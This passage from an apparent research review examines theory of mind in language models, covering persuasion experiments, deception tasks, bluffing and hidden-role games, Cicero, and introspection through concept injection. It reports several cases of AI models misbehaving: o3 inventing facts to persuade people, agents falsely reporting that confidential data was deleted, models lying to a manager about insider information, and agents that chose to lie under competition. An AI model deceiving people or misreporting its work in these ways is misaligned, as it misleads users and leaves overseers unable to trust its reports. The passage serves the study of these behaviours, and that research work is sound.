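The researchers collected 413 games in the second experiment, of which 47 were never finished. They excluded another 182 because the target's first choice didn't match the target's assigned preferences. That left 184 games, with between 35 and 62 in each group. The 182 exclusions can't reflect the persuaders' skill, because the targets made their first choices before receiving any messages. Including these games again made little difference to the results. But about half of the targets in finished games misapplied their assigned preferences at the start, so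 it is doubtful how closely the others followed theirs later.

The researchers also worked out what the bot would have chosen if it had received the same messages. In the hidden role-playing games, it would have agreed with the persuader only 2% of the time, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. The human targets don't appear to have been gullible, because they never made a worse choice than the bot would have. They made the same choice in 61% of games, a better one in 19%, and chose a different proposal with the same score in the remaining 20%. In a tie, the bot keeps its first choice, while a person can go along with the persuader without choosing a lower-scoring proposal. Some of o3's success with people may therefore be due to their willingness to oblige.

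The third experiment is closest to ordinary persuasion but has the least reliable data. Of 422 games, 52 were unfinished, and the researchers excluded 224 because the target's first choice didn't fit the survey answers. They kept only 41 of o3's 166 finished games, so the 94% in the table comes from just 18 games, of which o3 won 17. Its lead over people is more reliable than that figure, because o3 still did significantly better than human persuaders in both conditions when the excluded games are counted.

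The conversations also suggest how o3 persuaded people. One target asked how an ocean energy proposal would help marine ecosystems. The game specifies only whether a proposal increases, decreases or has no effect on something, but o3 described slow, shielded turbines, frames that act as artificial reefs, and a coral restoration fund worth 2% of revenue. The target eventually chose that proposal. These invented details would not affect the bot, which responds only to the nine facts.

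### Whether persuasion and planning theory of mind come apart

Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion and planning theory of mind are separable. In their view, people can represent beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour, while o3 relies on learned associations between situations and tactics. Their main evidence for the claim that o3 shows no sign of planning theory of mind is its 6% score against the bot in the hidden condition.

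They offer other explanations for that score, including noise in the classifier. GPT-4o decides whether each message contains a fact or a question, and the bot responds accordingly. The researchers checked 74 messages by hand and found that GPT-4o had missed the facts in 8 of the 34 messages that contained any. Such errors would hinder any persuader, but the revealed condition used the same classifier and o3 won 65% of its games there, so they can't account for most of the difference.

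A more serious possibility is that o3 did poorly with the bot because the bot was unhelpful. o3 learned from human conversation, in which people usually reveal what they want, so it may be good at picking up such hints and poor at dealing with a partner who never gives any. The human targets did volunteer information, which fits this explanation. But if o3 had used that information to choose the right facts, its messages to them would also have persuaded the bot, and they rarely did.

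Another possible explanation is that o3 has trouble with any task that requires gathering information over several steps before acting, whether or not another mind is involved. The results of the first experiment can't exclude this. The 2025 study included a version of the game in which the goal was to get an automated system to approve laboratory experiments, with no mention of thoughts or beliefs. Such a version could separate the two explanations, but 20 games are too few for a clear answer.

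The claim that o3 lacks planning theory of mind is also too strong, because o3 succeeded in the revealed condition. To win there, a persuader has to work out how each fact would change the target's preferences and choose the combination that leads to the right decision, which is already a form of planning about another's beliefs. Moore and colleagues respond that o3 could do this by matching the target's preferences against a list of facts, and they think the revealed condition requires only a limited form of the ability. On either view, o3 failed to find out what the target thought.

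The human results support a similar distinction. Human persuaders won 29% of games against the bot, yet their messages to role-players would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time. They presumably could still plan about other minds but didn't need to with a cooperative listener, so they asked fewer questions and used easier methods. Not using planning theory of mind in conversation is therefore poor evidence that a persuader lacks it.

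Neither study tested a model newer than o3. The closest evidence on later models comes from Slater and colleagues, who tested whether models could plant beliefs in characters by moving people and objects, for example to make Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she isn't. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the 40 human participants.

GPT-5 succeeded on many tasks even when it gave wrong answers to questions about the beliefs involved. It achieved 82% of the false-belief goals for which it answered every question correctly, and 73% of those for which it got at least one question wrong. Question-and-answer tests are evidently a poor guide to whether GPT-5 can plan for a belief.

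But these characters hide nothing and go wherever the model sends them. The task is therefore more like the revealed condition of MindGames, in which o1-preview and o3 already did well. GPT-5's success doesn't show whether a newer model would ask the right questions of a target whose beliefs and preferences it can't see.

### What makes language models persuasive

If models persuaded people mainly by understanding them as individuals, information about a listener should make a model much more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. When models were given a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible,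 opinions moved 8.3 points more than in a control group.

The researchers tried three ways to tailor the conversation to the individual. They gave the model the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, trained models on conversations accompanied by personal data, and used personal data to select the model's replies. The personal data included age, gender and party affiliation. The table compares the average gain from tailoring with the gains from other changes.

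| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Tailoring to the individual | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Picking the most promising reply, open models | 2.32 |
| Picking the most promising reply, commercial models | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o in conversation, compared with a written message | 2.94 |
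| GPT-4.5 in conversation, compared with a written message | 3.60 |

None of the tailoring methods added more than one point. Two of the eight strategies tested depend heavily on the listener's point of view. In moral reframing, the persuader appeals to the listener's own moral values, and in deep canvassing, the persuader draws out the listener's experiences without judging them. Both were less effective than the basic instruction.

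Factual claims were more effective, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion across the strategies. When told to focus on information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. The claims didn't have to be true to persuade, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This fits o3's success with made-up turbines and coral funds.

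Theory of mind may still contribute to persuasion, because the figure for tailoring measures only the benefit of knowing about someone in advance. Even without that information, a model can adapt to the views a person expresses during the conversation. This could be one reason why conversations were so much more persuasive than written messages. However, longer contact also gives the model time to present more facts, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

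To pick the most promising reply, the researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much a reply would change someone's belief, given the conversation so far. The persuading model wrote at least twelve candidate replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted change. Of the four steps from observation to choice, this system predicts the response to each action and chooses the best action, but it doesn't have to infer what the listener thinks or why. It can learn from past conversations which replies tend to work on people in general.

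Other studies disagree about tailoring. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises the best-known positive result, a 2025 study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues in which 900 people debated GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, its success rate was 64.4%, and its odds of persuasion were 81.2% higher than those of a human debater without such information. The 81.2% doesn't measure the effect of tailoring alone, because the comparison changes both the debater and the information.

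*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one of the studies it reviewed explicitly used personalisation. There was more evidence by November 2026, but *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) still describes the results as mixed. Messages matched to someone's personality or values can beat generic ones, while other large studies find that tailoring adds little to a strong generic prompt.

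Some of the disagreement may arise because researchers mean different things by tailoring. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) distinguishes signalling that a message is meant for the reader, giving readers information about themselves, and matching the content to whatever determines their behaviour. Putting a customer's name at the top of an email is the first kind, and it takes no understanding of the customer. Only matching the content comes close to planning theory of mind, so a positive result for personalisation in general doesn't show that a model's understanding of the person caused the effect.

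*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports experiments in which charity appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently raised less than generic ones. Correctly tailored appeals beat generic ones in the second study but not in the first, possibly because the writers and recipients were better matched in the second. A seller who wrongly assumes that most buyers care about price makes a similar mistake. If models often misjudge people, the small average benefit of tailoring could reflect larger gains from accurate judgements, partly offset by losses from mistaken ones.

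### Whether persuasion requires planning theory of mind

Persuasion in general does not require planning theory of mind. The clearest counterexample is Llama 3.1 8B. In the 2025 MindGames study, it won no more than 20% of games even when it was shown everything the target knew and wanted. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a differently tuned copy moved political opinions by about 6 points, or about 9 when a reward model selected its replies. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. o3 is a weaker counterexample because it planned well once it was shown what the target thought.

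These results don't rule out that persuasion requires some simpler theory of mind. A model that can hold a conversation about politics probably has some ability to track what the other person thinks, and none of these experiments tested whether a model could still persuade people with that ability removed.

Planning theory of mind may also matter while a persuader is learning. Moore and colleagues suggest that people may discover which tactics work by planning how to change someone's mind and watching what happens. After that, they can reuse the tactics without much thought, as the partners in the counting tasks did once they had a joint strategy. A language model could skip this stage, since it learns from the writing of people who have already been through it.

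Planning theory of mind could still be part of persuasion when extra facts do harm. In political conversations, each additional claim tends to help, so a persuader can do well without knowing much about the listener. In MindGames, revealing one fact too many can lose the game. A company bidding for a contract faces a similar risk if the buyer has firm requirements and would prefer a rival's offer after learning all the details. Moore and colleagues expect people to be more persuasive than o3 when listeners examine arguments carefully, because people can tailor their arguments to the listener. So far, the only such listener in their experiments has been the bot.

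## Deception and cooperation

Deliberate deception seems to require theory of mind. A deceiver has to leave someone believing something false, and it is hard to see how anyone could plan that without understanding that people can be wrong. Persuasion, which can rely entirely on true facts, doesn't require planning theory of mind.

### Whether deception requires theory of mind

*Understanding Large Language Models* explains that an agent that deceives someone on purpose must be able to represent a false belief, because its plan depends on the other person holding one. This argument goes back to Wimmer and Perner's 1983 false-belief experiments. The most widely accepted definition of lying, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, has the same requirement. On this definition, a liar makes a statement without believing it and intends someone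 else to believe it.

PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* summarises further evidence from Wimmer and Perner. After a story like the one about Sally's marble, children heard that the main character wanted to tell a friend where the object was, or to mislead a rival. A character who doesn't know that the object has moved will send the friend to the old place and the rival to the new one, accidentally telling the rival the truth. Children who knew where the character would look also got this right 85% of the time, whatever their age. Evidently, as soon as children could represent a false belief, they could use it to work out a deceptive plan. But they were predicting someone else's deception, and younger children can learn to point to the wrong cup simply because doing so wins them treats.

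Much misleading behaviour involves no plan to influence anyone's beliefs. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a chatbot that wrongly tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The chatbot may lack the facts and produce a plausible sentence, it may agree with the user because training rewarded agreement, or it may have a goal that the user's false belief would serve. The researchers call only the last of these strategic deception, although the chatbot's claim is the same in all three cases.

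Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, found real examples that are hard to classify. Twenty researchers spent two weeks testing AI agents that had email accounts and control of a computer. Some agents reported that they had deleted confidential information when it was still accessible. Such a report misleads the owner even if the agent never considered what the owner would believe.

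Recent surveys mostly repeat the argument. *AI Deception* (2025) lists theory of mind among the capabilities a system needs in order to deceive, along with self-knowledge, a model of the world and awareness of its own situation. Its passage on theory of mind is three sentences citing other work, including a simulation in which theory of mind could make agents less honest. The caption of its diagram makes the weaker claim that these capabilities "correlate with deception". *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) also predicts that advanced theory of mind will enable sophisticated deception, and compares this to people using theirs to exploit others.

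*AI Deception* also defines deception by its effects. A signal is deceptive if it gives the receiver a belief that differs from the sender's and leads the receiver to act to the sender's benefit. The definition doesn't require the sender to represent the receiver's belief, so theory of mind can't be a precondition for everything the survey counts as deception. It is a precondition for deception that aims at a false belief, but only because that aim already involves theory of mind. Finding out how often AI systems deceive in this way requires experiments.

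### False beliefs and lies across model generations

Hagendorff (2023), in *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, compared false-belief understanding and deception in ten models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In the stories, one room of a house contains an expensive object and another contains a cheap one. In the false-belief version, the model's character points a visitor who wants to see the expensive object to the wrong room, and the model has to say where the visitor will look. In the deception version, the visitor is a burglar, the character wants to stop the theft, and the model chooses which room to point to. Other stories used labels on boxes instead of rooms.

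In a second-order version, the burglar has heard that the character plans a trick. The burglar will presumably avoid whichever room the character points to, so the character has to tell the truth to deceive him. The table shows the percentage of correct or deceptive answers, and guessing would score 50%.

| Task | ChatGPT, rooms | ChatGPT, labels | GPT-4, rooms | GPT-4, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
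| First-order false belief | 98.8 | 83.3 | 99.2 | 97.5 |
| First-order deception | 89.6 | 97.9 | 98.3 | 100.0 |
| Second-order false belief | 85.8 | 93.8 | 95.4 | 98.8 |
| Second-order deception | 5.8 | 3.3 | 11.7 | 62.1 |

Older models did far worse. GPT-2 XL, for instance, chose the deceptive option about half the time. Across all ten models, first-order false-belief scores correlated with first-order deception scores at 0.61 for rooms and 0.67 for labels. With so few models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the usual level, so the correlation for rooms is not significant. The newer models were also better at most other things, so a common cause could easily produce correlations of this size.

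In the more informative second-order tests, ChatGPT usually predicted correctly where a suspicious person would look, but it almost always pointed a suspicious burglar to the wrong room, as if he would believe it. Predicting what a suspicious person would do was evidently not enough to deceive one, which is another case of a model inferring a mental state and then not applying it.

Hagendorff then told the models to think step by step about everyone's intentions, beliefs and knowledge. GPT-4's score on second-order deception rose from 11.7% to 70% for rooms and from 62.1% to 72.9% for labels, while ChatGPT did not improve significantly. The gains suggest that theory of mind contributes to this kind of deception, but the experiment did not include a comparison prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning without mentioning mental states.

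Hagendorff also removed the burglar, so that the model had no reason to mislead the visitor. GPT-4 then pointed to the wrong room only 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 59.6% when the prompt first had the model imagine that its wealth was at stake and other people were rivals. The stories still required the same understanding of false beliefs, so something else determined whether GPT-4 deceived. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) calls this the difference between capability, what a system can do, and propensity, what it tends to do. Theory of mind may be necessary for the capability to deceive but have little effect on the propensity.

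### Whether a lie depends on what the listener knows

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (September 2026), Shkolnikov objects that Hagendorff's stories gave the model the goal of protecting the object and stated what the burglar knew, so the model didn't have to infer a hidden mental state. Shkolnikov accepts that newer models are better at these tasks, but not that the tasks show a deceptive goal arising within a model.

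The objection doesn't count against theory of mind as a component of deception, because someone who follows an order to lie still has to work out what the listener will believe. But it suggests the tasks were too easy, since the model had only two rooms to choose from and didn't have to think of a deceptive plan. In one of Shkolnikov's own experiments, telling two models exactly how to mislead someone increased their preference for concealment by 48 and 24 percentage points, compared with giving them only a goal and a reason to conceal something.

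Another of these experiments tested for theory of mind more directly. A fictional trading program called Alpha has bought shares after receiving secret information, and its manager, Amy, asks whether it had any. In one version Amy knows nothing about the tip, and in the other she already knows everything, so a lie can create a false belief only in the first. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured the false answer before it chose one. When Amy didn't know about the tip, this preference was 33 points stronger in Gemma 4 and 13 points stronger in Qwen 3.6.

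This is better evidence than a correlation, since the experiment changed what the listener knew and kept the payoff neutral. However, the effect depended heavily on the question's wording. It was 59 and 25 points when the question was positive, but only 8 points and 1 point when it was negative. The sentence that says Amy knows about the tip also repeats that Alpha received it, which could remind a model of the true answer without any reasoning about Amy.

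### Bluffing and hidden roles

Researchers can use games to test deception without telling players when to deceive. In poker, for example, bluffing can be profitable even for a player who knows nothing about the opponent. Suppose a player with a worthless hand bets 100 chips when the pot already holds 100. The bluff wins 100 if the opponent folds and loses 100 if the opponent calls, so it is profitable if the opponent folds more than half the time.

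A poker player doesn't need a model of a particular opponent to decide how often to bluff. An opponent who risks 100 chips to win 200 by calling breaks even if exactly one bet in three is a bluff. An opponent can't exploit a program that bluffs at this rate by calling more or less often. The program can calculate the rate from the size of the bets or learn it by trial and error. A model of the opponent helps it win more, for example by bluffing constantly against someone who always folds.

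In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude play 20 sessions of poker, with 100 hands in each. In half of the sessions, the agents could keep notes between hands. The agents made simple bluffs in every condition, in 14% to 25% of hands. They made bluffs based on a prediction about a specific opponent only when they had notes, in 18.2% of hands if they also had advice on poker strategy and 11.6% if they didn't. One agent noted that an opponent tended to fold under pressure, then made that opponent fold by raising three times with weak cards.

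Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for behaviour resembling theory of mind. This is partly true by definition, because they assessed theory of mind from the agents' saved notes and did not allow the agents without memory to write any. Of the 56 descriptions of opponents in the notes, 55.4% were right about the direction in which the opponent differed from the rest of the table, which is no better than chance. The agents used models of their opponents to decide when to bluff, but there is little evidence that this made their bluffs more successful.

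In hidden-role games, players have to conceal which side they are on. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) explains why this requires second-order reasoning. A player who acts on secret information reveals their role only if the other players know that the player had that information. A deceiver therefore has to consider what others believe the deceiver knows.

The same reasoning might help catch deceivers. In Avalon, a few Evil players know everyone's role and try to sabotage the group's missions, while the Good players try to identify them from votes, results and conversation. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate 250 simplified games with three Good and two Evil players. They also generated an investigator's reasoning after each round, including what each player believed and what the strongest suspects wanted others to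 believe. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, to produce this kind of reasoning.

In 25 new games, the best detector named exactly the two Evil players 18 times, compared with 12 times before training. Claude Opus 5.5 also did so 18 times, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16 times. But all eight training runs included the nested beliefs, so the experiment can't show how much those beliefs contributed. Other parts of the training did matter. For detectors that learned only the investigator's reasoning, changing the rewards raised the average success rate from 33% to 64%, although the detectors wrote out the same kinds of beliefs either way.

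On 20 games between people, training improved the detector's guesses from round to round, but its final verdicts were exactly right in only 20% to 47% of games, depending on the version. The untrained model scored 20% with one prompt and 40% with another. Saad and colleagues have shown that a small model can learn to spot deception in generated games, but they have not yet shown that it learned theory of mind.

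### Whether deception came first

Deception could also lead to better theory of mind. Anyone who deals with deceivers has a reason to ask what others want them to believe, which gives the deceivers a reason to anticipate that reasoning. We have already seen some support for this in children, whose theory of mind improved after training in deception.

*An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) simulated societies of deceivers and investigators with different levels of theory of mind. The result was a cycle of dominance, in which investigators had to be one level above the deceivers to prevail. This shows that deception can favour higher levels once they exist. But the agents started with different levels, so the simulation doesn't explain how a system without theory of mind would acquire it.

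*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that, under competitive pressure, Gemini explicitly decided to lie in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%, even when the selection process did not specifically favour deception. These figures measure how often the agents chose to lie, so they provide little evidence of whether competition made them better at modelling one another.

Other simulations support the usual view that theory of mind leads to deception. In *Emergent Deception and Skepticism via Theory of Mind*, a buyer's actions reveal its preferences to a seller. When the researchers gave both agents recursive theory of mind and rewarded them only for their own gains, buyers began to disguise their preferences and sellers became sceptical, although no one had told them to deceive. Pressures other than deception can also favour theory of mind. In *Evolution of a Theory of Mind*, Lenaerts, Saponara and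 colleagues (2024) simulated the centipede game, in which players take turns to end the game or continue in the hope of a larger reward. The agents also evolved a limited ability to reason about others, provided they sometimes made mistakes and future gains were tempting enough.

More theory of mind isn't always better. In Hagendorff's burglar scenario, the owner should point to the wrong room if the burglar trusts him and to the right room if the burglar expects a trick. An owner who wrongly thinks a trusting burglar is suspicious will therefore send him to the valuables. Pointing to the wrong room is the better choice whenever the chance that the burglar expects a trick is below 50%, so an extra level of reasoning helps only if the owner correctly judges how many levels the burglar uses.

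*Between prudence and paranoia* reports a similar problem in a repeated ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of some money and the other accepts or rejects it. Simulated agents with suitably matched theory of mind were good at deceiving and reasonably sceptical, but those whose theory of mind was too sophisticated became paranoid and lost both trust and rewards. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* limits its agents to second-order reasoning because earlier research had found little benefit from deeper reasoning.

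A victim may not need to match a deceiver's level of theory of mind to detect deception. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) proposes that an agent facing an opponent too sophisticated for it to model should look for anomalies in the opponent's behaviour. The agent could then notice that something is wrong without working out what the opponent is thinking.

### Cooperation in groups

Cooperation also seems to need theory of mind, since partners have to anticipate each other. But a model can fail to cooperate for other reasons. In the game Battle of the Sexes, for example, Llama-3 coordinated poorly even when the researchers told it the other player's next move, so predicting its partner can't have been the main difficulty.

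*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tried to increase the use of theory of mind in a group of ten copies of GPT-4.1. Each agent guessed a whole number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate or see each other's guesses, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 103, ten identical guesses can't reach it, because they always add up to a multiple of ten. The agents have to guess different numbers, for instance with seven guessing 10 and three guessing 11.

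Some groups received only the rules. In others, each agent also had a persona, with an age, occupation and personality. Agents in a third set of groups had personas and were also told to think about what the other agents might do and how their actions might affect the group.

Riedl measured coordination by splitting up the information that two agents' guesses give about what the pair will do next:

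total information = unique to agent 1 + unique to agent 2 + redundant + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either agent alone, while synergistic information is available only from both together. For example, if two people each toss a coin, you need to see both results to know whether the coins match.

Groups given only the rules showed synergy but little shared direction. Personas gave the agents stable differences, and the instruction to think about others was associated with differences that complemented each other and served the group's goal. Neither redundancy nor synergy predicted success by itself. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) explains that performance improved only when both were present (β = 0.24, p = 0.014).

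The instruction therefore changed how the groups coordinated in a way that tends to correlate with success, though this is weaker evidence than a higher success rate would be. The instruction also reminded the agents of the group's goal, which might help without any reasoning about minds. A prompt that mentioned the goal but not the other agents would have been a better control. Personas alone made the agents take different roles, so that part of cooperation doesn't seem to require thinking about others.

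In *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022) concluded from simulated negotiations that thinking about a partner's thoughts may be more useful when the partner or situation keeps changing.

### Cicero

Meta's Cicero, a 2022 program that plays the board game Diplomacy, has to both cooperate and compete. The game's seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. An attack often succeeds only if another player supports it in the same turn, but nothing forces players to keep their promises.

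Cicero's designers made predicting the other players a separate step. A model trained on human games predicted everyone's likely moves from the board and the conversation so far. A planning algorithm then adjusted these predictions, assuming that players look for moves that benefit them but stay fairly close to how people normally play. Cicero chose a move that did well against the adjusted predictions.

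Cicero also used the plan to write its messages. Its language model received the move Cicero planned to make and the move it was seeking from the recipient, then wrote a message consistent with both. Any reply could change the predictions, and therefore the plan. In 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average.

Cicero was thus designed to use predictions of other players' moves when cooperating. But it didn't keep a separate record of what each player believed, so its success is better evidence for the value of anticipating people than for the value of representing their beliefs.

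Cicero's broken promises are hard to interpret because its messages were meant to match its plan at the time. It could promise support, receive new information and then attack. In that case, the ally would have been wrong to trust it, even though Cicero had never planned to create a false belief. Shi and colleagues describe the broken promises as premeditated betrayals and count them as strategic deception. To show that a betrayal was premeditated, researchers would need to find that Cicero was already planning to attack when it wrote the promise.

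## Self-knowledge, empathy and moral judgement

Kosinski's original examples of abilities that rely on theory of mind were empathy, moral judgement and self-consciousness. The experiments on self-consciousness mostly address the narrower question of whether a language model knows anything about its own knowledge, behaviour or internal activity, which is separate from whether it has experiences.

### Knowing oneself and knowing others

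According to Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel's *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), the philosopher Peter Carruthers has proposed that we learn about our own mental states through the same inferences we use to understand other people. For example, someone who keeps checking the clock may conclude that they are bored, just as an onlooker would. If Carruthers is right, theory of mind is a component of self-knowledge, and perhaps a prerequisite for it.

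The rival view is that we know our own minds first, then understand other people by analogy or by simulating what we would think in their place. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) suggests that a language model's understanding of itself could similarly be a starting point for understanding others. One of its examples is the Consequence Engine, in which a robot uses a model of itself to predict both the results of its own actions and what another agent will do. Other philosophers think we have a separate mechanism for monitoring our own minds, which needn't depend on understanding anyone else.

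Agüera y Arcas (2022) makes a stronger claim than Carruthers. *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* argues that much of intelligence is social and requires theory of mind, because people in a conversation have to model each other, including each other's models of them. Agüera y Arcas also adopts the psychologist Michael Graziano's theory that consciousness is what happens when we model ourselves the way we model others. In this theory, we need a simplified model of ourselves because we can't observe most of what our brains do, yet have to predict how we will feel about our choices.

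But the same essay suggests that learning complex sequences may unlock language, reasoning, planning, theory of mind and consciousness. If so, sequence learning would be their common cause, and a language model, which learns sequences, could acquire both theory of mind and self-knowledge without either leading to the other.

These views predict different results for language models.

| View | Prediction |
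|---|---|
| We read our own minds as we read others' (Carruthers) | A model that understands others can understand itself from similar evidence, but no better than an equally informed observer could |
| Self-knowledge comes first | A model understands itself before it understands others, and understands others best when they resemble it |
| A separate mechanism monitors the self | A model can be good at one and bad at the other, and may know things about itself that no observer could infer |
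| Modelling others produces a self (Agüera y Arcas) | Self-knowledge appears only in models that have theory of mind |

### Recognising one's own ignorance

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) compared 28 models' knowledge of themselves with their knowledge of others. Each model played a text game with a teammate and one or two opponents. The text described who put objects in which containers and who entered or left the room, but omitted any moves made while the model's own character was outside. One player then had to name the contents of a container, and a correct answer earned that player's team a point. Before the answer, the model could ask someone what was in a container, tell someone, or pass. Asking or telling reduced the score by half a point.

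If the teammate had to answer and had missed a change, the model should tell the teammate what happened. If the model had to answer and had left while others stayed behind, it should ask. Without written reasoning, the newest models did about as well as people at tracking their teammate's knowledge, but none did much better than chance at recognising their own ignorance.

Ackerman ran follow-up tests on models that had at least partly succeeded at tracking others. The table shows the average percentage of correct responses; guessing would score 50%.

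| Test, without written reasoning | Own knowledge | Teammate's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an action | 53.2 | 89.3 |
| Answering a one-word question about who knows what | 61.5 | 95.0 |
| Choosing an action, given a list of what everyone knows | 91.9 | 98.1 |

The models had difficulty working out that they didn't know something, but they could evidently act on that fact once the prompt stated it.

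This result is a problem for Carruthers's view, since a model that can infer its teammate's ignorance should be able to infer its own. It is a bigger problem for the view that self-knowledge comes first, because these models understood others but not themselves. However, the self-knowledge task is harder, because the model has to imagine a change that it missed, whereas it reads about the change that its teammate missed. A fairer comparison would use a teammate who might have missed something that the model didn't see either.

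The scoring may also have discouraged models from asking. Asking guarantees a point but carries a half-point penalty, so the model gains 0.5. Passing gains p on average, where p is the probability that the object is still where the model last saw it. Passing is therefore better whenever p is above 0.5, and a model might reasonably assume that nobody had touched the container. The scoring can't explain the poor answers to the one-word questions, though, because those questions carried no penalty.

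When they could write out their reasoning first, some recent models recognised their own ignorance as well as people did. Carruthers's view could explain this, because a model that has written "I left the room" can infer things about itself from text, as it does about its teammate. But written reasoning also improved performance on the other tasks, so the cause may be better reasoning in general.

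Ackerman found that when models answered without reasoning, their self-knowledge scores didn't correlate with their scores on any other task. This is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because the self-knowledge scores were all close to chance and so varied too little to correlate with anything. With reasoning, self-knowledge differed much less from the other tasks, and newer and more capable models tended to do better on all of them, as would be expected if these abilities had a common cause.

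### Predicting one's own behaviour

Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on the same information about the first. The first model must therefore have used something about itself that the second couldn't learn from the first model's behaviour. Carruthers's view doesn't predict such an advantage when both models have the same evidence.

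However, a model could have this advantage without representing its own mind, because it could predict what it would answer by starting to work out the answer. This is a form of simulation, so it fits the view that self-knowledge comes first, and a model could try to predict others in the same way. In the negotiations that Li and colleagues studied, the model did guess a partner's priorities more accurately when its own payoffs matched the partner's. But its payoffs were in its prompt, so it could rely on them without any insight into itself.

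In another experiment that Singh and colleagues describe, researchers trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when classifying things. The models could then report those weights accurately. They may have learned facts about themselves during training, as a person learns their blood type, instead of observing their decisions as they made them.

### Detecting concepts injected into a network

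A more direct test of self-knowledge is to change a model's internal activity and ask whether it notices. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes the method, which Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic devised in 2025, as "targeted digital neurosurgery". The researcher records the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, while it reads about a concept such as bread. Subtracting the activations for a neutral prompt leaves a pattern v associated with bread. The researcher then adds this pattern at one layer of the network while the model answers a question:

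new activations = original activations + α × v

The number α sets the strength of the injection. The model is told in the prompt that a researcher may have injected a "thought" and is asked whether it detects one.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), the best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and correctly named a concept injected into their activations in about 20% of trials at the most suitable layer and strength. They could report an injection before writing anything about the concept, so they weren't just inferring it from their own text.

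Lindsey also inserted the word "bread" as the model's previous reply. Opus 4.1 normally disowned the word as an accident. If Lindsey had injected the bread pattern before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. A person reading only the conversation would have no reason to judge the two cases differently, so this kind of self-knowledge isn't available to an outside observer.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the detection experiment with 821 concepts and two large models with publicly available weights. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7%, counting only coherent answers. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

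The models were much worse at identifying the concept. Qwen named it correctly at most 13.9% of the time at any layer, and Llama at most 12.9%. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began its reply, Qwen named the concept far less often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. A correct name often appears because the injection makes the model more likely to talk about that concept.

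In control tests at many layers, the models said yes just as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection. Even in a setting where this didn't happen, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so the injections did more than make it agree with strange suggestions, but such agreement could explain some of the apparent detections.

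Singh and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish a concept injected into their activations from an odd prompt. In some trials, they left the activations alone and told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these trials as injections. Even when offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, the models couldn't reliably separate the two cases. The researchers point out that a simple program could report tampering whenever a number in the network passed some threshold, and such a program would be accurate without representing any mental state.

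Some evidence suggests that models have more information about their internal states than they report. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model detected only 0.3% of them by default, but 39.9% when given a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its answers also carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected; perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give about 3.17 bits. Lederman and Mahowald object that this measure could reflect the model's increased tendency to mention the concept, with no recognition of it.

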